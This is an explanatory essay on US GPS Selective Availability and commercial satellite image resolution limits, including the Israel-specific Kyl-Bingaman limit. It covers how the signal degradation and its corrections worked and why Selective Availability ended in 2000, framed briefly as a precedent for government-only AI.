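# GPS Selective Availability and satellite image limits as precedents for government-only AI

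## What did the United States hold back from GPS and satellite images?

The Global Positioning System (GPS) uses American military satellites whose radio signals let anyone with a suitable receiver work out their position and the exact time. Until May 2000, the United States government deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice it called Selective Availability (SA). For years it also limited how sharp an image American companies could sell from their privately owned satellites. Both restrictions are possible precedents for artificial intelligence, where a government might also want to reserve the most capable systems for itself.

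A stricter image limit applied only to Israel and had a different purpose. Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment in 1996 to protect Israel by stopping US-licensed companies from selling more detailed images of the country than other commercial sources offered. The policy network Al-Shabaka, in *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception*, traces the law to 1995, when President Clinton declassified more than 860,000 old spy satellite photographs. Senator Jon Kyl argued that such releases could harm Israel's security. Al-Shabaka campaigns against the limit, but the text in the U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on H.R. 3230, National Defense Authorization Act* fits its account, since the section covers licences for non-federal bodies and the release of the government's own pictures of Israel. The section does not restrict what American officials may look at, and it does not shield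 American territory, as the analyst Matt Korda pointed out in NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* (2023). The US government ended up with a sharper view of Israel than the public could buy from American companies, but this reserved tier was a side effect of the law.

### How a GPS receiver finds its position

GPS satellites carry atomic clocks and circle the Earth at about 20,200 kilometres, according to *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, an explainer from the US standards institute NIST. Each satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time the signal left. The receiver subtracts that time from the arrival time and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The signal takes about 0.067 seconds to arrive from a satellite directly overhead.

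If the receiver had a perfect clock, three satellites would be enough, since three distances fix latitude, longitude and height. Receivers have cheap clocks, though, as the surveying specialist Leick, in *How do GPS devices work?*, explains, and light is fast enough to make small timing errors expensive. A receiver clock that runs one millionth of a second ahead makes every satellite appear 300 metres too far away. For this reason engineers call the raw measurement a pseudorange: the distance that the receiver infers from travel time, before it removes its own clock error. For satellite number *i*, leaving aside smaller errors such as delay in the atmosphere, the pseudorange is

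*pᵢ* = √[(*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)² + (*z* − *zᵢ*)²] + *c·b*

Here *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* and *zᵢ* are the satellite's known coordinates, *x*, *y* and *z* are the receiver's unknown ones, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the receiver's clock error. The receiver times all the signals with the same clock, so *b* is the same in every equation. Four satellites give four equations, which is enough to solve for the four unknowns. In practice, receivers use every satellite in view to improve the estimate.

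The fourth satellite lets the receiver correct its own clock error, but not errors that differ from one satellite to the next. Because the signals travel at the speed of light, a timing error of about three billionths of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by a metre. Whoever runs the satellites can therefore greatly affect how accurately everyone else can determine their position.

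A National Academies study from the 1990s describes two codes that the satellites send: an open one for anyone (the coarse acquisition or C/A-code) and a precision code (the P-code), which the military normally encrypts. The open code carries the Standard Positioning Service. The encrypted code carries the Precise Positioning Service, for the armed forces and other users whom the Defense Department authorises. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), which summarises their work at the research organisation RAND, lists the civilian service as accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to 20 metres or better. NIST lists GPS today as accurate to 4.9 metres.

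### How to measure the sharpness of an image

The usual measure of a satellite image's resolution is ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller GSD means a sharper image. Penn State's course page *Resolution* gives a GSD of a metre or less for the commercial satellite QuickBird, about 15 to 100 metres for the government's Landsat series, and hundreds of metres for sensors such as MODIS.

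Each pixel covers a square of ground, so halving the GSD quadruples the number of pixels. For many years American companies could sell images of Israel no sharper than 2 metres, until the Commerce Department allowed 40 centimetres in July 2020, as the space news site Payload reported in *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*. That fivefold change in GSD gives twenty-five times as many pixels. An ordinary car is a smudge of about two pixels at 2 metres but fills about fifty at 40 centimetres. An analyst can still see a new housing development at 2 metres, but Al-Shabaka cites two Oxford archaeologists who found that looting pits show up only in images sharper than a metre.

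One satellite can have several GSD figures because its sensors differ. Ikonos, an American commercial satellite launched in 1999, took black-and-white images at 80 centimetres and colour images at 3.2 metres, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Celebrating IKONOS*.

### Three ways to create a capability tier

A capability tier is a difference in quality that a government sets between what it can use and what others may use. The United States created such tiers in three ways across GPS and satellite imaging, and it used more than one of these ways for each technology.

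Under Selective Availability, the US military deliberately made the open GPS signal less accurate, though users with the right equipment and keys could avoid this. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) describes the degradation as global, so it affected American hikers and shipping companies as much as foreign armies.

When private companies make a product, a government can limit what they sell to less than their equipment can produce. In 2014 DigitalGlobe had two satellites that could take black-and-white images at resolutions of 0.41 and 0.46 metres, but its licence capped sales at 0.50 metres. It had to blur its data before selling it, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*. The limit on images of Israel was also a cap, but it applied to only one place.

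Finally, the United States kept separate, better equipment for itself. The government ran its own spy satellites and classified their pictures. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) expected commercial satellites to approach the capabilities of military ones around the turn of the century, but with operators who would sell images to anyone who could pay. GPS had a similar arrangement, in which the same satellites sent an open signal and an encrypted one that only authorised receivers could use.

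The choice affects how a tier can end. If the government has degraded a signal or capped the sharpness of images a company may sell, the better product already exists and an official can release it with one decision. In 2000, the White House told owners of GPS receivers that their devices would be ten times more accurate after midnight, at no cost to them. DigitalGlobe could sell sharper images from its existing satellites as soon as it got permission. The government can't open a spy satellite to the public with a similar order. It can release the pictures, but those that President Clinton declassified in 1995 dated from 1960 to 1972, so the newest were more than twenty years old.

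### Who controlled the supply

The government owned GPS. The Defense Department developed it for about $10 billion. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the full study by Pace and colleagues, describes it as a military space system operated by the Air Force; the Space Force runs it now. The government needed no outside consent to degrade the civilian signal. No company lost a product it had built, although makers of civilian receivers had to work with a less accurate signal.

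Detailed satellite images were also held by secretive agencies at first. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 let private companies operate imaging satellites with a licence from the Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A presidential directive followed on 10 March 1994, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems*. The act and the directive permitted companies to launch satellites with a resolution of one metre or sharper, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*. Space Imaging lost its first one-metre satellite in April 1999 because of a launch vehicle problem, and put Ikonos into orbit that September.

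The government controlled commercial images through licences, which bound only the companies that needed them. This gap existed before the American industry had really started. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 1999 that a joint American-Russian venture was already selling images over the web that showed objects as small as two metres across.

### The 1983 promise of civilian access

On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 drifted off its route from Anchorage to Seoul and into prohibited Soviet airspace. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House (1983) announced that the United States would make GPS available to civilian aircraft once the system became operational, which it expected in 1988.

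The United States considered civilian use of GPS well before its 1983 announcement. The Pentagon memo that set up the programme in April 1973 asked its designers to consider civilian needs. The project's management plan of July 1974, which The Space Review quotes in *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*, provided for an unencrypted signal for both military and civil users. In 1981 the Defense Department announced a policy of civil access. These documents support Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, who disagrees with the many histories that treat the 1983 announcement as the moment when a secret military system opened to the public. Pace and colleagues call it the first American pronouncement on civil use of GPS, but Weeden found no record of any directive that year that changed policy on the programme.

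President Reagan added a public pledge. Weeden thinks it probably sped up existing plans for aviation, and former officials recalled that colleagues kept citing it in later arguments between civilian and military agencies. But the White House offered airliners "three-dimensional positional information" without giving a figure for accuracy, so a deliberately coarse civilian service did not break the pledge.

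The military wanted a coarse civilian service because a hostile state could use the open signal to guide a weapon with a cheap receiver. Pace and colleagues assessed this threat in 1995 and worried most about cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft and could use GPS to hit large fixed targets. They found that GPS improved the accuracy of Scud-type ballistic missiles by only 20 to 25 percent, with no appreciable military effect, and that most of this gain was available from the civilian signal even with SA on. They judged the overall threat minor at the time but likely to grow, so the case for degrading the signal rested mainly on future cruise missiles.

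GPS also arrived later than the White House had expected. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 delayed the second generation of satellites, which carried the full equipment for SA, by two years. Civilians got a complete worldwide service only in December 1993, about three months before the directive on commercial imaging. The two restrictions therefore overlapped for much of the 1990s. The dates below for the Israel limit also draw on *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), a NOAA briefing.

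| Date | GPS | Satellite images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1973 | The Pentagon sets up the joint programme that becomes GPS | | Weeden |
| September 1983 | The White House promises access for civilian aircraft | | White House |
| February 1989 | The first satellite with full SA equipment reaches orbit | | Pace and colleagues |
| 1990–91 | The government turns SA off for the Gulf War, because its troops are using civilian receivers | | Pace and colleagues |
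| 1992 | | A new law lets private companies operate imaging satellites | Trajectory Magazine |
| December 1993 | The civilian service becomes available worldwide, at 100 metres | | Pace and colleagues |
| March 1994 | | A presidential directive sets policy for commercial imaging | NOAA |
| 1996 | President Clinton decides to end SA within ten years | Congress passes the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment | Weeden; Brothers |
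| 1998 | | The limit for Israel becomes 2 metres | Brothers |
| September 1999 | | Ikonos reaches orbit | Trajectory Magazine |
| May 2000 | The government switches SA off | | White House |
| December 2004 | President Bush's policy accepts that GPS must compete with foreign systems | | Weeden |
| 2014 | | DigitalGlobe's general limit moves from 0.50 to 0.25 metres | SpacePolicyOnline.com |
| July 2020 | | The limit for Israel moves from 2 to 0.4 metres | Payload |
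| August 2023 | | NOAA lifts resolution restrictions, but the Israel limit stays | Payload |

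## How did Selective Availability make civilian GPS less accurate?

The designers of GPS expected the open code to be accurate to about 100 metres and the precision code to about 10 metres, even without deliberate interference, according to *The Global Positioning System: A Shared National Asset* (1995), a National Research Council study. Tests with the first satellites showed a much smaller gap, so the military had to create most of the difference between the two services on purpose. In the late 1970s a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the US military, recommended limiting civilians to 300 to 500 metres for national security reasons. The Defense Department first set the civilian figure at 500 metres. It announced a change to 100 metres on 28 June 1983, two months before the loss of flight 007, and activated SA on 25 March 1990.

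### Changing the clock and the orbit data

A GPS satellite sends receivers the time its signal left and its position at that moment, and SA could falsify both. Engineers called the changes to the clock "dither" and the changes to the orbit data "epsilon".

A satellite's atomic clock times its codes and sets the frequency of the carrier, the radio wave on which the codes travel. Dither varied the frequency of this clock, so the satellite's time ran slightly ahead of true GPS time and then slightly behind it. If the clock is 80 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) ahead, the satellite sends its code 80 nanoseconds early, but the time stamp doesn't show this. The signal arrives early too, so when the receiver subtracts the stamped time from the arrival time, it gets a travel time 80 nanoseconds too short. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so the satellite appears 24 metres closer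 than it is.

The pseudorange equation then has an extra term:

*pᵢ* = *ρᵢ* + *c·b* + *eᵢ*

Here *ρᵢ* stands for the true distance to satellite *i*, and *eᵢ* is the error that SA adds for that satellite. The receiver can still solve for its own clock error *b*, but not for the *eᵢ*, because each additional satellite adds another unknown. If the military had shifted all the satellite clocks by the same amount, receivers would have counted the shift as part of *b* and still found the right position, although their time would have been wrong. The errors had to differ between satellites to make positions less accurate, and the *NAVSTAR GPS User Equipment Introduction* (1996), an official handbook on receivers, confirms that SA could cause large differences between satellites at any instant.

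Epsilon worked through the navigation message, the data that each satellite broadcasts along with its code. The message includes numbers that describe the satellite's orbit, and the *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Signal Specification* (1995) sets out the equations that turn them into coordinates. If the numbers are slightly wrong, the receiver calculates the wrong position for the satellite. The resulting range error depends on the direction in which the position is shifted. A shift of 50 metres directly towards the receiver causes an error of 50 metres. The same shift at 60 degrees to the line between satellite and receiver causes an error of 25 metres, and at right angles to that line it has almost no effect.

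Dither seems to have caused most of the error. Another National Research Council study, *Airborne Geophysics and Precise Positioning* (1995), shows the range error for one satellite on a day when the military turned SA off at about 18:00. The typical error (root mean square) fell from 22 metres to 0.25 metres. The analysts measured the carrier and attribute nearly all of the error to dither and the natural drift of the clocks. The Council's GPS study put the typical range error from SA as a whole at 24 metres, which leaves little error attributable to epsilon. One satellite on one day is weak evidence, but a receiver maker's *Operational Manual (Online Help)* also describes SA as mainly a manipulation of the clock.

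### How authorised receivers removed the errors

The Defense Department didn't publish its method for generating the errors. In an email to a mailing list, *What, Me Worry?* (1993), Phil Karn, an engineer at the chip company Qualcomm, described what outsiders had inferred. He wrote that each satellite added noise from a cryptographic generator to its time, so that it seemed to have a worse atomic clock than it had. A receiver with the right key could generate the same sequence of errors and subtract it. If the sequence made a satellite appear 24 metres too close at a given second, the receiver added 24 metres to its measurement. This inference fits the National Research Council's statement that receivers with the appropriate keys could eliminate the effects of SA.

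The encryption of the precision code was a separate feature called anti-spoofing. Spoofing means sending a receiver imitation GPS signals so that it calculates a false position. To prevent this, the satellites combined the precision code with a secret code, so an enemy without the key could not imitate the result. The encryption also kept civilians from using the precision code. SA added errors to the signals rather than encrypting them. The errors affected the open code, the precision code and the carriers because the same clock drove them all. Dither would therefore still have affected a civilian who had the decrypted precision code.

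Without SA, encrypting the precision code would have given military users only a small advantage in accuracy. The official handbook gives a range error without SA of 13.0 metres for the precision code and 15.7 to 23.1 metres for the open code, both at the 95 percent level, so even the largest civilian error was less than twice the military one. Most of the difference comes from the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere that delays radio signals by an amount that depends on their frequency. Satellites sent the precision code on two frequencies, so a military receiver could compare the two arrival times and calculate the delay. They sent the open code on only one, so civilian receivers had to estimate the delay with a model.

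Some civilians suffered more from the encryption than from SA. Scientists who mapped the Earth from aircraft could remove nearly all the effects of SA with a second receiver, according to *Airborne Geophysics and Precise Positioning*, but they needed both GPS frequencies for precise work. With anti-spoofing on, their receivers had to measure the second frequency without the code, which meant averaging the signal for about a second, a thousand times longer than before. In a moving aircraft, the receiver often lost the signal. Finding it again could take 5 to 10 seconds, during which the plane flew about a kilometre.

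The military had to protect the output of its receivers as well as the keys. Anyone with both a corrected and an uncorrected range for the same satellite could subtract one from the other to recover the SA error. The handbook describes corrected ranges as classified data, which stand-alone military receivers generally didn't release. A military station that broadcast such data needed an encrypted link.

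### How a range error becomes a position error

The *Standard Positioning Service Performance Specification* (1995) gives the Defense Department's official accuracy figures for civilians. Horizontal error would stay within 100 metres 95 percent of the time and within 300 metres 99.99 percent of the time. The 95 percent limits were 156 metres for height and 340 nanoseconds for time.

The official figure for the military's Precise Positioning Service was 16 metres, meaning that half of all positions fall within 16 metres of the truth in three dimensions. To allow a direct comparison with the civilian figure, the handbook converts this to a horizontal error of 21 metres at the 95 percent level. The civilian service's error was therefore nearly five times as large as the military's.

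Range errors of about 25 metres could produce position errors of 100 metres because of geometry. If two satellites lie in nearly the same direction from the receiver, their signals give almost the same information, and a small error in either range moves the calculated position a long way. Satellites spread widely across the sky limit this effect. Engineers express it as a number called the horizontal dilution of precision (HDOP), and a lower HDOP means better geometry. A common rule of thumb is:

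horizontal error at about 95 percent ≈ 2 × HDOP × typical range error

The typical range error combines several sources. Because the sources are independent, they sometimes cancel, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. The National Research Council calculated it with and without SA:

| Source of range error | With SA (metres) | Without SA (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0.0 |
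| Ionosphere | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 25.3 | 8.1 |

The council used an HDOP of 2.0. With SA on, the horizontal error is 2 × 2.0 × 25.3, or about 101 metres, which matches the official limit. With SA off, it is about 32 metres. With better satellite geometry, at an HDOP of 1.5, the same range errors give 76 metres with SA on and 24 metres with it off. Removing SA cuts the error to about a third in both cases.

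Because the errors are squared before they are added, civilians couldn't solve the problem by buying a better receiver. SA accounts for 576 of the 642 square metres under the square root, or about 90 percent. A perfect receiver, with no noise and no error from reflected signals, would have reduced the total range error by less than 10 centimetres.

A civilian who could stay in one place could also reduce the error by averaging readings over time. The calculated position moved by about a metre every second, according to the 1995 performance specification, and after about four minutes the error was almost unrelated to its earlier value. Suppose a surveyor averages 25 readings taken four minutes apart. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the average is five times more accurate than a single reading, so an error of 100 metres falls to about 20. That matches the precise service,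 but it takes more than an hour and a half. In practice the gain would be smaller, since errors from the atmosphere change more slowly. SA was much more effective against moving receivers that needed an immediate position, such as those on the cruise missiles that worried American planners.

### How differential correction works

A second receiver, placed at a point with known coordinates, could remove most of the SA error within seconds. This reference station calculates its true distance to each satellite, compares it with the distance it measures, and broadcasts the difference. Nearby receivers subtract that difference from their own measurements.

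Suppose a station calculates that a satellite is 21,000,000 metres away but measures 21,000,030. It broadcasts a correction of 30 metres for that satellite. A nearby ship measures 21,012,530 metres to the same satellite, subtracts 30 and gets 21,012,500. It does the same for the other satellites, each with its own correction, and then solves for its position as usual. The station's own clock error would add the same amount to every correction, so the ship's receiver would treat it as part of its own clock error.

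The station could instead broadcast the error in its calculated position. This is simpler, but the ship would then have to use the same satellites as the station. With eight satellites in view, there are 70 ways to choose four, and each gives a different position error. The official handbook therefore recommends sending a correction for each satellite, which takes only eight numbers.

The station didn't need a key or any knowledge of how the military produced the errors. SA had this basic weakness because the satellites sent the same false signal to everyone, so anyone who already knew their position could measure the error and tell others.

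Corrections went out of date because the clock error kept changing. The 1995 performance specification allowed the range error to change by up to 2 metres per second, so a correction that was ten seconds old could be wrong by 20 metres. Stations therefore also broadcast how fast the error was changing. If the error was 30 metres and growing by half a metre per second, a ship could subtract 35 metres ten seconds later.

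This leaves only the error from changes in the rate itself, which is ½*at*², where *a* is the acceleration of the range error and *t* is the age of the correction. The National Research Council used a typical acceleration of 4 millimetres per second squared. After 10 seconds the ship's correction is off by 0.2 metres, so the council concluded that a system with that tolerance would need an update every ten seconds. The same formula gives 1.8 metres after 30 seconds, 7 metres after a minute and 29 metres after two minutes. By then the error is larger than the typical SA error that the correction was meant to remove. The official handbook likewise warns that civilian corrections older than about two minutes may give worse results than no correction at all. Corrections for the precise service, which had no dither, could stay useful for ten minutes or more.

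The National Research Council reported in 1995 that the Defense and Transportation departments had agreed to limit how quickly the range errors could change. Faster changes would have made corrections harder to use. The published performance specification included these limits, so designers of correction systems could work out how often their systems had to transmit.

Distance between receivers mattered less for SA errors than for natural ones. A satellite's clock error is the same for every receiver that can see it. An orbit error looks slightly different from different places, but the difference is small because the satellites are so high. If epsilon shifted a satellite's reported position 100 metres sideways, the resulting range errors at two receivers 100 kilometres apart would differ by at most about half a metre. Atmospheric errors vary more with distance, because signals to distant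 receivers pass through different air. The handbook puts the practical limit at about 250 kilometres, beyond which a user does better with a model of the atmosphere than with the station's measurement of it. Networks of stations can cover larger areas by estimating how the delays vary from place to place.

Surveyors used a more precise version of the same idea. They subtracted one receiver's measurement of a satellite from another's, which removed that satellite's clock error, including the dither. Then they subtracted the result for a second satellite, which also removed the clock errors of both receivers. They measured the signal's carrier wave, which has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, and a receiver could measure a fraction of that. The hard part was working out how many whole waves lay between satellite and receiver, which could take several minutes. They could then find the position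 of one receiver relative to the other to within centimetres.

Differential correction could therefore make civilian GPS more accurate than the uncorrected military service. The handbook gives an accuracy of around a metre for ordinary real-time corrections, against 21 metres for a military receiver working alone. In its performance specification, the government promised that two civilian receivers within 40 kilometres of each other could find their relative position to within a metre, excluding errors from the receivers themselves. Including those errors could raise the figure to 6 metres, still much better than the uncorrected military service. Civilian users needed a reference station and either a radio link or time to process the data later. More organisations began providing these links during the 1990s, which weakened the case for keeping SA.

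### Measurements before and after the switch-off

The military stopped adding errors at about 04:05 Universal Time on 2 May 2000, shortly after midnight in Washington. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a collection of measurements on the government's GPS website, includes plots from eleven stations as far apart as Antarctica, Alaska, Kenya and China. The errors in height shrank at all eleven stations at the same time, over a minute or two.

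The clearest comparison comes from a station at Erlanger, Kentucky, which recorded its position every 30 seconds. On 1 May, with SA on all day, 95 percent of the positions fell within 45.0 metres. On 3 May, the first full day without SA, 95 percent fell within 6.3 metres. The National Geodetic Survey, which published the comparison, said that in a football stadium, you could tell only whether you were on the field or in the stands with SA on, but could tell which yard marker you were standing on with it off.

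Even before the switch-off, errors at Erlanger were much smaller than the official 100 metres. One reason is that its receiver used both frequencies, which removed the ionospheric delay, but this makes little difference with SA on. Geometry probably matters more, since a receiver that uses many satellites usually has a lower HDOP than the 2.0 the National Research Council assumed. Without the ionospheric delay, the council's range errors come to 24.4 metres with SA and 4.1 metres without it. With an HDOP of 0.92, these correspond to horizontal errors of 45 metres, the same as measured at Erlanger, and 7.6 metres, fairly close to the measured 6.3.

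An ordinary single-frequency civilian receiver would probably not match the accuracy at Erlanger. With ionospheric error included and the same good satellite geometry, its error without SA would be about 15 metres. The White House was similarly cautious, telling hikers and hunters to expect an accuracy of 20 metres or better.

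## Why was Selective Availability switched off?

President Clinton ended SA in May 2000 after the Pentagon told him it no longer needed the feature. Civilian users had wanted SA gone for years, and correction services had already made it easy to get around, but the military kept SA until it had another way to deny GPS to an enemy. The White House also hoped to discourage Europe from building Galileo, a rival system, although officials played this down in public.

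### The Gulf War

The military first turned SA off about six months after activating it. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a government briefing note, SA was off from September 1990, when American forces were preparing for the Gulf War, until 1 July 1991. Many US troops carried commercial receivers, so SA made the troops less sure of where they were.

Commanders turned SA off again for the operation in Haiti in 1994 and 1995, according to *The Global Positioning System: Charting the Future*, a joint report by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council (1995). The two bodies found this anomalous because the United States kept SA for use against enemies but turned it off when sending troops to face them.

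The problem in both operations was that American soldiers carried civilian receivers, so neither operation shows that SA would have been useless against a better-armed enemy. The military evidently still valued SA, because it switched SA back on after the Gulf War. Pace and colleagues recommended in 1995 that the Pentagon depend less on civilian receivers. But by then civilians and companies were buying nine out of ten GPS receivers, so soldiers were likely to go on using commercial models.

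### The government's own correction services

Other parts of the government were meanwhile helping civilians get around SA. The Coast Guard was setting up radio beacons that broadcast differential corrections to ships. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned a network of 24 reference stations, the Wide Area Augmentation System, which would send corrections to aircraft by satellite. The National Research Council noted in 1995 that both services would give civilians better accuracy than turning SA off would.

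The two agencies would have needed some of this equipment even without SA, because some aircraft operations require an accuracy of a metre or less, and pilots need a warning within seconds if a satellite's signal goes wrong. But SA made the work harder. The National Research Council calculated that without SA, a clock correction would stay accurate enough for about 22 minutes instead of ten seconds.

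Corrections could also help people to whom the Pentagon wanted to deny accurate positions. Pace and colleagues simulated radio beacons in Northeast Asia and found that thirteen 120-watt transmitters could cover large areas. The signals reached further at night, when they reflect off the upper atmosphere. A country at war could use a neutral neighbour's beacons, which the United States could hardly attack without widening the conflict, or place its own beside hospitals. Pace and colleagues estimated that where such networks existed, a hostile state might produce weapons guided by corrected GPS within 12 to 18 months.

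SA may have hastened its own failure. Pace and colleagues thought it had probably pushed some users towards correction services, because accuracy of 100 metres wasn't good enough for those users' work. As these services spread, SA mattered most to people with only a basic receiver, such as hikers and small-boat owners.

### What the 1995 studies recommended

Congress commissioned a study of the future of GPS from the two academies. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence, and Laurence Adams, a former president of the arms company Martin Marietta, chaired the academies' panels. The White House commissioned a separate study from RAND, where Pace and colleagues spent a year on it.

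Both studies concluded that SA was losing its military value, but they disagreed about what to do first. The two academies wanted the military to set SA to zero immediately and deactivate it after three years. Until then, the country's top command could restore it to its previous level. They described SA as a mental "crutch" that had kept the Pentagon from preparing to block an enemy's use of GPS directly. Removing it would force the military to develop jammers and train troops to use them, which the National Research Council thought would take less than three years.

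Pace and colleagues at RAND "did not find a compelling economic or national security reason" for having SA either on or off in peacetime, and thought the argument over it had distracted officials from more important matters. They advised the government to keep SA until it had consulted other countries and demonstrated suitable countermeasures, such as jammers. The government later followed that sequence, which is one reason SA lasted until 2000.

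If American forces jammed the civilian code in a war zone, they could also stop their own receivers from locking on to the encrypted code, because most military receivers had to find the open civilian code first. The academies therefore urged the Pentagon to buy receivers that could find the encrypted code directly.

### The case for keeping SA

SA's defenders could argue that it was useful even though a determined enemy would get hold of corrections. Corrections were harder to use than the ordinary civilian signal, and the Pentagon believed that enemies were more likely to exploit the ordinary signal in the near term. SA also made GPS look unreliable to foreign armies that might have built their weapons around it.

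Pace and colleagues found that SA could be quite effective in protecting small, hardened targets, such as bunkers, from GPS-guided cruise missiles. A missile that lands 100 metres from a bunker will probably leave it standing. SA made little difference to attacks on large or soft targets, or to attacks with chemical or biological weapons.

The defenders also warned that if the military turned SA off in peacetime, civilians would come to depend on the better signal. A president would then find it politically difficult to degrade the signal again, even in a war. On this view, the government should keep SA on all the time so that it would be available when needed.

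The academies replied that civilians, including pilots, ships' captains and emergency services, were coming to depend on GPS even with SA limiting its accuracy to 100 metres. To confuse an enemy, the military might have to raise the error well above that, which would endanger these users and damage the economy. The government was therefore already losing the freedom that SA's defenders wanted to preserve.

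The argument that corrections were harder to use than the plain signal also had a weakness. Pace and colleagues thought it would be relatively simple to jam the radio link carrying an enemy's corrections. But a military that could do this over a battlefield could also try to jam GPS there, and would then need SA much less. SA was most useful where the United States had no jammers, such as in an ally's territory in the first days of a surprise attack.

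Finally, the likely attackers had few missiles. Pace and colleagues estimated that potential adversaries had between tens and the low hundreds of precision weapons, and assumed that each important target would take two to six missiles. At that rate, 100 missiles could attack about 17 to 50 targets. The United States had fired 288 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the Gulf War, only a small part of its precision weapons. American forces also needed air defences against such missiles whether SA was on or off.

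This was a reasonable case for keeping SA until jammers were ready, but a much weaker one for keeping it permanently, since corrections for it were spreading and the burden on civilians was growing as more of them used GPS.

### The 1996 directive

The U.S. Congress acted against SA before the White House did. A section of its *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Pentagon from using SA after 1 May 1996. The ban would lapse if the secretary of defence sent Congress a plan for improving GPS, including ways to deny it to hostile forces. Congress was threatening to take SA away to make the Pentagon develop a replacement.

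President Clinton issued his own policy about five weeks before that deadline, after what Aviation Week's *Clinton Policy Opens GPS Accuracy To Civil Users* called "months of interagency wrangling". The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) announced an intention to end SA "within a decade", while giving the military enough time and money to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide every year whether to continue SA, on the advice of the secretary of defence and other officials. The directive also ordered the Pentagon to find ways of preventing hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use.

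The military got up to ten years to prepare, and civilian users got a final date. The US GPS Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the policy and told FlightGlobal that foreign customers could now invest with confidence. But the directive left room for delay, because it stated only an intention and made the end of SA depend on military preparations.

### Why the end came in May 2000

In December 1998 Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, asked the staff of the Joint Chiefs to plan for the end of SA. He described what followed at the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), led by Lane, Clinton's science adviser, on the day of the announcement. Working groups from the armed services and the intelligence agencies studied the question for 14 months and reported on 17 February 2000 that the military could set SA to zero. In March the government's GPS board considered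 the recommendation, and a council of senior intelligence analysts agreed that more accurate civilian GPS would do minimal harm to national security. The State Department told allied governments about the plan, and none objected.

William Cohen, the secretary of defence, sent his recommendation to the White House on 26 April. Two days later Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, and Neal Lane, the science adviser, passed it to Clinton in a secret memo, which the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) since made public. They quoted Cohen's judgement that SA had "minimal military utility", which the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed. Clinton signed the order the same day, a Friday, and the Air Force carried it out early the following Tuesday.

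Officials said the main reason for the timing was that the military had shown it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region while civilians elsewhere went on using it. Money called this the only condition that had held up the decision. The final test took place shortly before the February report. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) also cited the demonstration, along with threat assessments and the benefits to civilians.

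The record supports this account of the timing. RAND had advised the government in 1995 to demonstrate countermeasures before giving up SA, and the 1996 directive told the Pentagon to develop them. The decision came about ten weeks after the report that followed the last test. But outsiders can't check how good the method was, because Money refused to describe it and the library has blacked out almost all of Cohen's memo.

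The military was willing to give up SA once it could deny GPS regionally, but the pressure to end it came mostly from civilian demand. Hans Binnendijk, who worked on the National Security Council from 1999 to 2001, called the commercial reason "by far the biggest" in ADST's *The Un-Dithering* (2020), an oral history from an association that records American diplomats' memories. He recalled that the Pentagon had planned to keep SA for at least five more years. Schlesinger, who had chaired one of the 1995 panels, then visited him and persuaded him of what accurate civilian GPS could do. The council asked the Pentagon whether it could protect itself in some other way, and the Pentagon answered that a fairly small and simple device could jam the signal in one region.

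Money and Binnendijk disagree about who started the process. Money credited the Defense Department, while Binnendijk remembered the White House pushing the department to move faster. Money's date of December 1998 falls before Binnendijk joined the council, and Binnendijk was speaking in 2009, about ten years after the events. The Defense Department probably began the review, and the White House then pressed it to act quickly on the results.

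The decision surprised people outside the government. According to Aviation Today, many observers had thought SA might end in 2003 or 2004, and no one had expected May 2000. That was six years before the final deadline, but the directive had set 2000 as the first year for a formal decision, and the first report to the president was due that October.

### Galileo and other explanations

Russia already had its own satellite navigation system, GLONASS, and did not degrade the civilian signal. The academies expected GLONASS to have a full set of satellites in 1995 and to be about as accurate as GPS without SA. This strengthened the argument that SA could not keep accurate positions from an enemy for long. GLONASS was weaker as a commercial rival. Pace and colleagues expected it to remain a supplement to GPS unless American support for GPS faltered, and by 2000 Russia had let so many satellites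 fail that GLONASS could no longer provide continuous worldwide coverage. The memo to Clinton does not mention GLONASS.

In the memo, Berger and Lane told the president that ending SA now might influence the Europeans, who were deciding whether to build Galileo. "We hope to discourage Galileo's development," they wrote. On 1 May a reporter asked whether competition from foreign systems had prompted the decision, and James Baker, the head of NOAA, replied that it was "not really a driver". The Clinton Presidential Library's documents show that this answer was misleading, at least about the advice the president had received.

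Galileo was still probably a secondary motive. The memo puts it after the military assessment and the benefits to civilians, and Binnendijk also ranked it second. He recalled that the Europeans planned to charge for their service, which would make sense only if the free American signal was inadequate, so making that signal accurate would weaken their business case. He added that the United States preferred that Europe spend its defence money on something else.

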